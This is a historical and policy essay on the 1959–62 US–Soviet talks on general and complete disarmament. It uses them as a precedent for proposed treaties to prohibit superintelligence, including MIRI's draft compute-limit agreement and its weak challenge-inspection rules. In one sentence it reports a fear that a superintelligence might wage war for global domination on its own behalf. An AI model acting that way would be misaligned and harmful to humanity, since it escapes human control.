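# General and complete disarmament as a precedent for comprehensive AI treaties

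## What was general and complete disarmament, and what did Washington and Moscow agree on?

Advocates of a comprehensive AI treaty propose binding all the major powers to halt or prohibit the most advanced AI, with international verification. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. From 1959 to the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated under the United Nations over a similar bargain, in which rival states would give up a whole capability and let outsiders check that they had done so.

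General and complete disarmament meant abolishing all national armed forces and weapons, except what a state needs for internal order, under international control. States would keep armed police but abolish their armies, navies, air forces, general staffs and war ministries. Arms control is much less ambitious, since it sets agreed limits on weapons or their use but leaves national armed forces in place. Nuclear disarmament falls somewhere between the two, because it would eliminate nuclear weapons but leave conventional forces. Diplomats at the time cared about these distinctions. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative at the UN, used "arms control" as an accusation in November 1961, when he complained that it was what the Americans really cared about (United Nations, *First Committee, 1195th Meeting*, 1961).

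### The road to the talks

The Soviet Union acknowledged the difficulty of checking for hidden weapons well before the talks began. For years it had demanded an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, regardless of inspection. On 10 May 1955, its delegates presented a new plan to a five-power UN subcommittee and admitted that "there are possibilities beyond the reach of international control for evading this control" and making bombs in secret. Premier Nikolai Bulganin was blunter the next day, saying, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the US disarmament agency, treats the 10 May admission as the end of Soviet demands for an uninspected ban, but points out that it contradicted the same plan's call for complete nuclear disarmament.

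Moscow offered a modest remedy. Fixed posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields would guard against surprise attack, and settling the main cold war disputes would build the trust that inspectors could not. Western delegates were still pleased, because the plan adopted much of their own position on troop numbers and timing. The French delegate said it looked "too good to be true". But by September 1955 the United States had placed a "reservation" on all its earlier disarmament positions, saying that the problem of control, which the Soviet plan had raised, needed more research.

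On 18 September 1959, Nikita Khrushchev, speaking for the Soviet Union in the UN General Assembly, called on all states to disarm completely within four years and keep only police or militia with light firearms. His argument for complete rather than partial disarmament was largely about inspection. Partially disarmed states could still attack, he argued, so they would go on fearing each other, and a state that fears attack will not show foreigners its bases and arms factories. Once all weapons were gone, "States will have nothing to hide from each other". Until then he would accept control over disarmament, but he was "against control without disarmament", which he said would turn inspectors into collectors of intelligence.

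This is a decent argument about the end state, but it is much less useful on how two armed rivals would get there, and Soviet diplomats were in no hurry to explain that. Vasily Kuznetsov set out the stages three weeks later, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1026th Meeting* (1959). The United States, the Soviet Union and China would first cut their forces to 1.7 million men each, and Britain and France to 650,000. All states would then disband their remaining troops and leave their foreign bases. They would destroy nuclear weapons and missiles only in the last stage. Kuznetsov thought it inadvisable to go into all the details of control before agreement in principle.

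The General Assembly took up the goal in Resolution 1378 of 20 November 1959, which called on governments to make every effort to achieve a constructive solution of the problem of general and complete disarmament. The United Nations' catalogue entry, *General and complete disarmament* (1959), records that the resolution passed without a vote. Governments had little reason to object, since the wording committed them only to try, and President Eisenhower and Khrushchev had used almost the same words about general disarmament in a joint communiqué that September.

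A Ten-Nation Committee, with equal numbers of Eastern and Western delegations, began work in March 1960, but the Soviet delegation walked out in June. The two powers then turned to direct talks. President Kennedy's disarmament adviser was John McCloy, a former head of Chase Manhattan Bank and former High Commissioner in occupied Germany. He and Zorin held three rounds of talks in 1961, in Washington from 19 to 30 June, in Moscow from 17 to 29 July and in New York from 6 to 19 September.

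In the opening round, the two sides disagreed over whether there should be one treaty or many. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, Zorin pressed for a single treaty with a deadline for the whole programme. He asked why the Americans, if they would accept time limits for particular measures, could not add them up. McCloy was willing to work on a total treaty but wanted to put smaller measures into effect as soon as the two sides agreed on them. Zorin suspected a plan to replace disarmament itself with isolated measures and a good deal of inspection. He also thought it senseless to bring in other countries before the two powers had settled what the negotiations were for. McCloy was ready to start without that agreement, and his position would matter in September.

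The political setting was very unfavorable. When McCloy called on Khrushchev on 26 July, they talked mostly about Berlin, and according to the Soviet *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), Khrushchev said his scientists had suggested building a bomb of 100 million tons of TNT. The Berlin Wall went up in August, and at the end of that month the Soviet Union broke the moratorium on nuclear tests. But non-aligned governments, meeting in Belgrade at the start of September, pressed for disarmament, calling it the most urgent task of mankind in a declaration that the United Nations later reprinted.

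### The eight principles

The negotiators finished on 19 September 1961. The next day Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the American representative at the UN, sent the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961) to the General Assembly. It is usually called the McCloy–Zorin statement, after the men who negotiated it. Some reference works date it 20 December 1961, when the General Assembly acted on it. The two governments recommended the principles as guidance for later negotiations, and neither agreed to destroy anything.

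The goal in Principle 1 is general and complete disarmament and an end to war as "an instrument for settling international problems", with reliable procedures for settling disputes peacefully to accompany both. Principle 2 lets states keep the non-nuclear arms and forces they need to maintain internal order and protect citizens. Principle 3 lists what states must eliminate: armed forces and bases, arms production, all nuclear, chemical and bacteriological weapons, the means of delivering them, and military training and spending.

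Under principle 4, states would disarm in agreed stages, with a time limit for each measure and each stage. They would move to the next stage only after a review and a decision that they had carried out and verified everything in the last one, and once any extra inspection arrangements for the new stage were ready. This was a compromise between the two sides' positions in 1955, when, as Clemens and Griffiths set out, the Soviet side wanted stages to follow one another on a fixed timetable and the West wanted each transition to wait for a report from the control body. Principle 4 does not name the body that would take the decision, so it leaves open whether one of the great powers could hold up the whole process by refusing to agree that a stage was complete.

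Principle 5 requires balance, meaning that no state or group of states may gain a military advantage at any stage. Everyone could sign that, but it is hard to apply because the two arsenals were made up of different things. Within two months, Zorin told the United Nations committee that the Soviet Union was ahead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons and had no bases abroad, whereas the United States had bases all round it. An early cut in delivery vehicles that left the bases alone would therefore weaken the main Soviet defence and leave an American means of attack intact. Even if both sides cut the same percentage of a weapon, the side that depends on it more loses more.

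Principle 6 covers inspection and has the strongest language in the statement. An International Disarmament Organization, with every party as a member, would operate within the framework of the UN, and its inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places" as far as effective verification required. No government could refuse them entry, whereas the Soviet plan of May 1955 had left the handling of violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block a decision. Equally important, access extends only to what verification needs, and the principle ties the extent of control to "the disarmament measures being carried out in each stage". A reader could take that to mean that inspectors could check only the missiles a state was scrapping.

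Principle 7 obliges states to supply agreed manpower for an international peace force with agreed types of armaments, because disarmed states will still quarrel, and one of them may rearm in secret or send a large police force over a border. The force is meant to let the United Nations "effectively deter or suppress any threat or use of arms" in violation of the UN's purposes and principles. This mattered a great deal to the Americans. In *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Rostow told Kennedy that McCloy's fundamental proposition was that general and complete disarmament "can only be achieved in a world of law". For the Soviet side, disarmament was itself the objective.

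A force able to defeat any state that cheated could also coerce any other state, so every state's security depended on who commanded it. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2*, addressed this danger with a draft provision that no state or group of states should be able to turn the force to its own purposes against the UN Charter. The final text omits that safeguard and mentions only arrangements to make the force effective. In November Zorin described the Soviet scheme, in which the Security Council would command the force and draw on the police or militia contingents that states had kept. Each permanent member could therefore have vetoed any action against itself.

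Principle 8 settled the June dispute with a compromise. States should work without interruption towards the total programme, but they may also agree on and carry out early measures, provided these do not prejudice the total programme and can form part of it.

### The sentence they left out

McCloy submitted the American draft on 14 September. Four days later Zorin accepted all of it except one sentence in principle 6, which required verification both that agreed reductions took place and that the armed forces and armaments a state retained did not exceed agreed levels at any stage. McCloy agreed to drop the sentence, but in a letter to Zorin dated 20 September he wrote that it expressed "a key element in the United States position" and that the position had not changed. Zorin replied the same day that his government supported control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments. Both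 letters are in the 1961 volume of *Documents on Disarmament*, an official American collection.

Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and burns 300 of them in front of inspectors. If the declaration was honest, 700 missiles remain, but if the state hid another 50, 750 remain. The inspectors cannot tell which is true from the wreckage. To find out, they would have to check what the state still has, which is called verification of retained forces.

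How much the missing 50 matter depends on how far disarmament has gone. Suppose the state follows the schedule in the later American outline treaty, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962). The treaty cuts armaments by 30 percent, then halves the rest, then abolishes what remains.

| Point in the process | Declared missiles left | Hidden missiles | Hidden as a share of declared |
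|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| After the first stage | 700 | 50 | 7% |
| After the second stage | 350 | 50 | 14% |
| After the third stage | 0 | 50 | No declared missiles remain |

The extra 50 missiles change very little against a rival with 700, but they become decisive once the rival has none, because their owner then has the only missile force left. To gain this advantage, the cheat only has to keep quiet about them while everyone else honours the treaty.

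When the United Nations committee debated the matter in November, Stevenson argued that verifying the destruction of a weapon was pointless without a guarantee that the same state was not building two more. Under the Soviet view of inspection, he said, states would "disarm in public while remaining perfectly free to rearm in private".

Zorin, who had spoken before Stevenson, complained that the Americans wanted inspectors to examine everything while states destroyed very little. He said the only practical disarmament measure in the first stage of the new American programme was a cut in each side's forces to 2.1 million men, yet inspectors would cover all the remaining forces and armaments as well as the atomic industry. He called control over armaments without their destruction "a legalized espionage system". This was partly propaganda, but it also had a military point. To confirm that 700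 missiles remain, inspectors have to learn where they are, and the other side could use that information to target them with its own remaining 700. The Soviet Union stood to lose more from this than the United States did. Finkelstein (1962) observed in *Arms Inspection*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that Soviet strategic strength depended far more on secrecy.

Opening retained forces to inspection is riskiest for the inspected state early on, when its rivals are still heavily armed, while failing to open them is riskiest for everybody else when few weapons remain. Moscow did promise full access once disarmament was complete. But by then inspectors would be searching a very large country for weapons whose original number they had never established, and the Soviet government had said in 1955 that secret production could escape them. Stevenson had the stronger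 argument about verification, but it gave Moscow no reason to take the early risk.

Finkelstein summarized the Soviet position as "no more control than there is disarmament" and the American position as "no more disarmament than there is control". He was impatient with analysts who measured how close the parties had come on paper, because "the key differences are revealed in the language that remains unreconciled". That seems right for the McCloy–Zorin statement, because the sentence the negotiators dropped would have settled what the inspectors in principle 6 were to inspect.

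### Why the Americans signed anyway

Washington had entered the September round with little wish for an agreement. In instructions dated 2 September, it warned its delegation that, with the Berlin crisis and the Soviet tests under way, agreed principles would "be a sham rather than reality", and told it to make no undue concessions. The State Department expected little from resuming the talks beyond helping the United States look reasonable.

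Zorin's acceptance of nearly the whole American text changed the American delegation's calculation. *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department of State*, a secret cable of 18 September for the president, McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean, sets out the delegation's reasoning. Refusing over one sentence would look like hunting for a pretext, especially since the United States had said all along that it would negotiate without any agreed principles. The Soviet side was asking Washington only to leave the question for later, not to change its view. Agreement, the delegation wrote, "would break Soviet monopoly" on the subject and give it "a distinctly American twist".

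That last reason addressed a worry in Washington about Moscow's motives. That April, intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders saw agitation over disarmament as "a prime opportunity" to further their political purposes in the non-communist world, according to an estimate quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The analysts were less sure how far those leaders wanted actual agreements. The cable shows that the American delegation was also thinking about political advantage. But it does not show that McCloy and Dean thought the principles worthless, since they told Kennedy that nothing in the remaining text was inconsistent with the American position.

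To protect the point they were giving up, they would file the American memorandum on inspection at the UN, write the letter to Zorin, and repeat the demand in both the American disarmament plan and the public debate. They also wanted officials to tell the press that this was "a fairly limited step" and that disarmament was not just around the corner. Secretary of State Dean Rusk took the same line in a telephone call with the White House on the evening of 19 September. He said he was sure they could live with the statement, but "it is not a disarmament agreement or plan".

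The two governments had not yet agreed on who would negotiate a treaty. Moscow wanted a body with equal numbers of socialist, Western and neutral states. Washington proposed adding ten countries, chosen by region, to the old Ten-Nation Committee, and objected to the idea that the world divided neatly into three blocs. An Eighteen Nation Committee did not meet until March 1962, in Geneva, where each side put forward its own draft.

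## Why did the Geneva talks fail, and what came out of them?

The Eighteen Nation Committee opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962 with seventeen delegations because France refused to take its seat. Washington had reason to expect this, as McCloy (1961) had reported in *Memorandum from McCloy to President Kennedy, August 11* that the French preferred to stay away from any disarmament proposal for the time being. The committee's members were the countries of the failed Ten-Nation Committee and eight from outside the two alliances: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). China had no seat. The communist government in Beijing was outside the United Nations, where the government on Taiwan still held China's place.

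Under the American plan, the second stage of disarmament could not begin until every "militarily significant" state had joined. France had been testing nuclear weapons since 1960 and China had an enormous army, so the plan depended on two governments that were not taking part in the talks.

The Soviet and American representatives served as permanent co-chairmen. Their first progress report, Zorin and Dean's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference*, describes how the committee divided its work. Full sessions dealt with general and complete disarmament. A committee of the whole took up smaller measures to reduce tension, and the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States discussed a ban on nuclear tests in a separate subcommittee. Meetings were private, but the public could normally read the transcripts two weeks later. After 46 full sessions the committee had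 a working draft of the treaty's preamble, which still contained alternative wording.

### The two drafts

The Soviet delegation submitted a complete draft treaty on 15 March. The American delegation followed on 18 April with an outline that left many details to later annexes. The table compares the Soviet draft with the American outline, as published by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

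| | Soviet draft treaty | US outline |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Six months of preparation, then stages of 15, 15 and 12 months: four years in all | Two stages of three years each, then a third whose length the parties would agree |
| Missiles, bombers and other means of delivery | All go in stage one | 30 percent go in stage one, half the remainder in stage two, the rest in stage three |
| Nuclear weapons themselves | All go in stage two | Production of material for them stops in stage one; stocks shrink in stage two and go in stage three |
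| Soviet and American forces | 1.7 million each after stage one, 1 million after stage two, then only police | 2.1 million each after stage one, 1.05 million after stage two, then only forces for internal order |
| Foreign bases | All close in stage one | Agreed bases, at home or abroad, close in stage two, the rest in stage three |
| Who decides that a stage is complete | The International Disarmament Organization, whose organs decide by two-thirds | The organization's Control Council, with disputes going to the UN Security Council |
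| Who commands the UN peace force | National commanders at first; after stage three, a joint command of Western, socialist and neutral representatives, acting by agreement | Left for the parties to settle during stage one |

In August 1962 the United States changed its procedure for moving between stages. Each move would now need the approval of two-thirds of the Control Council, including both the United States and the Soviet Union. Stevenson (1962) sent the amendment to the United Nations that November in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*. The McCloy–Zorin statement had left open whether a great power could hold up the process, and the amendment allowed either country to do so. The Soviet draft gave no country an explicit veto over these moves, but it fixed the length of every stage in advance. Clemens and Griffiths point out that nobody explained how a fixed timetable could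 be kept if a vote went against moving to the next stage.

The McCloy–Zorin principle of balance ruled out a military advantage for anyone at any stage. Neither draft met that test.

The first stage of the Soviet plan required states to scrap rockets of every range, all their submarines, and any aircraft, surface warship or artillery piece that could deliver a nuclear weapon. Warships had to stay in territorial waters while this was done. Fifteen months into the cuts, the United States would have had no way to deliver a nuclear weapon and no troops or bases in Europe. The Soviet Union would have lost its missiles too, but its remaining 1.7 million men would have been on the same continent as West Germany and France, while the American army would have been across an ocean.

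American defence officials had already decided they could not accept this kind of exchange. In *Letter from Gilpatric to McCloy, August 10* (1961), Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that the United States had to keep a nuclear "equalizer" against the larger conventional forces of the Soviet Union and China. A government can recall soldiers quickly, but he considered the destruction of missiles and bombers "for practical purposes an irreversible step".

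The American order of cuts was more gradual, and would have left each side with 70 percent of its missiles and bombers after three years. But it would have cut Soviet missiles while leaving American bases in place, a flaw Zorin had complained of in November 1961. According to the United Nations record of that speech, he also recalled that the Americans had first proposed the figure of 2.1 million men in 1957, and had said openly that it would not interfere with sending troops to their overseas bases. Gilpatric's letter suggests Zorin's suspicion was reasonable, since the Pentagon would accept "equitable" and "proportionate" cuts in manpower if the words meant "small United States reductions as compared with large Soviet reductions".

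### Two attempts to close the gap

The Americans tried to meet the Soviet objection to inspection with a scheme for searching a country piece by piece. Each state would divide its territory into zones and declare the total forces and armaments in each, without giving their exact location. The other side would choose a zone, and the inspected state would have to reveal where everything in it was only after that choice. Inspectors would then search the zone from the air and on the ground, while other arrangements guarded against anyone moving weapons in or out. The zone would stay open to inspection afterwards, and more zones would follow as disarmament went on, until inspectors had covered the whole country by the end of stage three.

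This was a clever idea because it let inspectors check retained forces without opening everything at once. Suppose a state has 30 zones and inspectors open nine of them during the first stage. If the state has spread 50 hidden missiles over five zones, and the inspectors choose without any clues, they have about an 86 percent chance of opening at least one of those five. If all 50 missiles are in a single zone, the chance falls to 30 percent. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore hide everything in one zone, which would give it a 70 percent chance of getting through the first stage undetected, though the risk of discovery would grow with each later stage.

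Moscow was concerned about what inspectors would learn even if the Soviet Union declared its weapons honestly. If its declared missiles were spread evenly, inspecting the same nine zones would show the Americans where 30 percent of them were, while the United States still had most of its own missiles. The Americans would also choose the zones, and could start with those of interest to their air force. Clemens and Griffiths record that Soviet negotiators rejected the scheme as "inspection prior to disarmament" and therefore as espionage.

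Moscow also made concessions in the summer of 1962. In July it accepted an American figure of about 30 percent for the first cut in conventional arms. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko was willing to consider five years instead of four, and to split the difference on manpower at 1.9 million. But Moscow wanted the 30 percent cut to cover all conventional arms, including small weapons that are easy to hide, and it proposed banning major joint manoeuvres, which would have ended NATO exercises.

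The most important concession came on 21 September, when Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that both powers could keep "an agreed, strictly limited number" of intercontinental, anti-aircraft and anti-missile missiles on their own territory until the end of the second stage. American scientists had suggested such a "nuclear umbrella" two years earlier at a Pugwash conference in Moscow, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. The umbrella was meant to let each side deter an attack while both gave up the rest of their arsenals.

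The umbrella addressed the American fear of being left without an equalizer, but it made secretly retained missiles a bigger problem, since 50 of them would double a permitted force of 50. The Soviet government still refused to let inspectors check what a state kept. The offer also left out bombers and submarines, and American bases abroad would still have closed in the first stage.

Western diplomats never found out how far Moscow would go. When they asked for details in November, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin replied that they must first accept the idea in principle. By then there was even less trust, because Soviet ships had been carrying nuclear missiles to Cuba in the weeks when Gromyko made his offer.

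### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that neither side was negotiating seriously. Clemens and Griffiths conclude that Moscow "seems not to have expected or sought serious negotiations" on its comprehensive plans of 1957 to 1962, and that it offered them mainly as propaganda while more serious talks went on about partial measures. They make a tentative exception for the last months of 1962. Their study concerns Soviet conduct, but American officials also considered how their own plan would be received. McCloy urged Kennedy to present it himself in a major UN speech, and told him that Stevenson would soon be commenting on its "marketability" there.

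Propaganda explains much of the behaviour in Geneva, including Tsarapkin's demand for agreement in principle, but it explains less well why the two plans differed as they did. Gilpatric's letter was secret, and in it he went through the American draft clause by clause, down to the supply of tritium, which the American stockpile needed continuously. He may have doubted that Moscow would ever sign, but he was clearly checking what would happen to the United States if it did.

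Khrushchev's private remarks also support the view that inspection and secrecy could not be reconciled. Two Soviet officials, Usachev and Sukhodrev (1961), recorded his conversation with McCloy on 27 July 1961 in *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*. Khrushchev repeated his charge that early inspection was spying, and said that comparing the two arsenals might give the Americans a reason to abandon the process. He would let nobody near his missiles and launch pads as long as the United States kept bases abroad. The Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than his boasts suggested, so inspection would have revealed that weakness as well as potential targets.

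The Soviet draft followed the same policy and put off full access for inspectors until after the third stage.

Another explanation is that no order of cuts was safe for both sides. The Soviet plan of 1959 left nuclear weapons until last, while the plans of 1960 and 1962 began with missiles and bombers. Khrushchev told McCloy that he preferred to start with delivery systems because bombs are easy to hide but useless without a way to deliver them: "Bombs are not grenades, you don't throw them by hand." He was also willing to start with ground weapons and keep missiles for a while if the Americans preferred that. Clemens and Griffiths fault both Soviet sequences because each would have radically changed the balance between nuclear and conventional forces, in one direction or the other.

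I̶nspection and sequence were really one problem.

Disarmament would have been safe partway through only if both powers kept some weapons for a long time, as the nuclear umbrella would have allowed, and each could inspect what the other kept. The Soviet government would not allow these inspections while the United States was still armed, and the United States would not disarm without them. This explanation fits the record better than propaganda alone, because officials on both sides gave the same reasons in private as their diplomats gave in public.

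The two sides also disagreed about the UN peace force. The American outline called for a force so strong that "no state could challenge it", which would have made the United Nations something close to a world government. The outline would also have required states to accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in legal disputes from the second stage. Soviet negotiators objected that a force outside the Security Council's control would create a "superstate". Zorin argued in April 1962 that outside regulation of this kind could only hold back social change and national liberation movements. The Soviet Union proposed a force that could act only when Western, socialist and neutral representatives all agreed, so it could never have acted against a great power.

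Washington was probably not ready for a world government either. The outline did not specify who would command the peace force, and the August amendment kept an American veto over every move to a new stage. Khrushchev had asked McCloy whether the Americans would ever allow a Secretary-General from a socialist country. Still, the peace force did not stop the talks in 1962, because the Americans planned to create it only in the second stage and the delegates never agreed on the first.

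### The smaller treaties

The test ban talks ran into the same dispute over inspection. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air, but they could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit some of the doubtful sites. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering up to three visits a year, and the United States had come down to seven. Neither would move further. That summer American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and left underground tests out of the ban. The treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and required no on-site inspections.

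The Eighteen Nation Committee went on to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1965 and 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article VI committed all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and ...". The article sets no deadline for a disarmament treaty. The United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977) reprinted the two drafts of 1962 among the documents that governments still cited most often.

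This history can be read as a success for the larger goal. The first stage of the American outline contained a test ban, a ban on putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit, a promise not to pass nuclear weapons to other states, and a fast line of communication between heads of government. By 1968 separate agreements covered all four, although the test ban was only partial. The committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty had also been set up to discuss general and complete disarmament. The years of argument had some value too, according to *Lessons Learned* (Sliwon, 2015), a report for the British American Security Information Council, a think tank. Sliwon thinks the two powers learned a great deal about each other's security concerns, even though each suspected the other of negotiating for tactical reasons.

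Sliwon's own account, however, mostly supports the opposite reading. She writes that diplomats came to see the total programme as unrealistic and turned to limits on testing, deployment and the spread of nuclear technology. The dates also support this reading. Formal test-ban talks had begun in 1958, a year before Khrushchev's speech, so the larger plan included an existing proposal. Moscow had insisted that a direct line to Washington be part of a wider disarmament agreement. It dropped that condition in April 1963, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement in June.

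The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 complicates both readings, because it frightened the two governments into wanting some agreement quickly. Sliwon says it led directly to the test ban and then to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The crisis and the decision to treat small measures separately seem to explain the test ban and the hotline better than the plan for complete disarmament does. There is a stronger case that the goal of complete disarmament contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the treaty's disarmament clause, Article VI, was part of what the nuclear powers offered to states that were giving up the bomb for good. Many of those states now feel cheated by how little disarmament followed.

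## How do proposals for an AI treaty use the history of disarmament?

Proposals to give up or prohibit advanced AI draw heavily on nuclear history, but they seldom seem to mention general and complete disarmament. They usually cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the START and INF treaties on American and Soviet missiles, and the Baruch Plan. The United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

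As early as 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, cited the Baruch Plan in a *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy argued for relinquishment, or deliberately giving up the development of technologies judged too dangerous, and applied the idea to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Governments never adopted the Baruch Plan, so Joy's more hopeful example was the American decision to give up biological weapons, shortly before the 1972 convention banning them. But the convention has no inspectors, and Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation.

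The Baruch Plan has since become a standard reference. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some treat the plan as a warning. Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance, so an AI treaty that preserved one country's lead would probably seem just as unfair to its rivals. Others treat the plan as encouraging, because the fact that governments discussed it at all suggests that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical ideas respectable. The review does not mention general and complete disarmament, although some of the 43 works may.

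In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so the Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon it did not yet have. By 1961 both sides had large arsenals. Finke assumes that Chinese AI models are about seven months behind American ones, which would make the current situation much more like 1961 than 1946.

Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, goes back to 1946 to support a treaty against war. Draper fears that a state will use a superintelligence to wage war for global domination, or that a superintelligence will wage such a war for itself. Under the proposed treaty, states would formally stop declaring war. The treaty would also seek to end existing wars and prevent a pre-emptive war against an emerging superintelligence. Draper opens with a quotation from Baruch and regards 1946 as a "critical juncture" that humanity missed. Draper suggests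 that a breakthrough in fusion energy, expected between 2025 and 2035, might offer another. The aim of ending war is close to the first McCloy–Zorin principle, but the negotiators of 1961 tied that aim to abolishing armies. The aims in Draper's introduction concern states' conduct rather than their arms.

Other proposals would prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, called for a ban until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely. The statement is one sentence long and cites no precedents. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe, published a full draft of one possible version of such a ban.

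### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to control AI mainly through compute. They measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Developers could train existing models further, using up to 10²³ FLOP.

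The draft also limits how many chips anyone can hold without supervision. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Somebody with a cluster below this limit could still break the rules, but only very slowly. An H100 in realistic use performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

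A limit on compute would not stay effective on its own, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it.

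The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. This part of the draft is closer to Joy's proposal than to the McCloy–Zorin statement, which did not cover scientific knowledge.

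An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

Each article comes with precedents. The registers of chips follow START I, the monitoring of chip factories follows the INF treaty, and the cameras in data centres follow the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for states accepting limits below what they already had. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, discusses many of the same examples. Neither text mentions McCloy, Baruch or general and complete disarmament. Scher and colleagues name the Eighteen Nation Committee in a footnote, but only as the place where diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

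The proposals cite precedents to show "that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Only treaties that governments concluded can show this, so the proposals take their examples from those. This is a fair way to defend a single clause, but it leaves out every negotiation that failed, including the one in which two superpowers discussed giving up their main source of power.

### The draft beside the 1961 principles

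The table follows the order of the eight principles.

| Subject | McCloy–Zorin statement | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Abolish national armed forces and end war | Prevent anyone from building superintelligence |
| What states keep | Non-nuclear forces for internal order | Existing AI models, monitored data centres and AI for specific uses such as medicine |
| What states give up | Armies, bases, weapons and arms production | Large training runs and some research |
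| Stages | Agreed stages with time limits, and a review before each new one | The largest chip clusters come under monitoring first |
| Balance | No military advantage for anyone at any stage | The same limits for all parties, but no clause on balance; the United States gives up its lead |
| Inspection | Access "without veto" wherever verification requires it | Constant monitoring of declared sites; visits to suspected sites need the council's consensus |
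| Enforcement | A UN peace force | Action by individual states, including military strikes |
| Early measures | Allowed if they do not prejudice the whole programme | Declarations, hotlines and exchanges of data come before any limits |

Scher and colleagues adopt the American position of 1961 on verification and base their whole system on checking what each state retains. Each party would submit a register of its chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips" and the U.S. will assume the same about China. Stevenson made much the same argument about missiles.

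The timetable is less convincing. The main text gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect finding the smallest ones to take two years. They also designed the checks for the AI of mid-2025. They accept that once models can do much of AI research, inspectors would have to police how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, and that this would be harder.

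The draft is weakest on hidden sites. A party that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and the draft does not require a member to stand aside when the site is on its own territory. The United States and China could therefore each block any such inspection on its own territory, which restores the veto that the 1961 principles excluded. The inspected country also has a say in choosing the inspectors and need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

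Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has almost the opposite rule. Under it, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The veto would matter less if the two countries could find hidden sites without inspectors. Both would keep using satellites and other intelligence, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. That should be enough to find very large data centres. Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 H100s would be fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about one with 1,000, which could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in twelve days. A challenge inspection is most useful for a site of about that size, but the host could refuse it.

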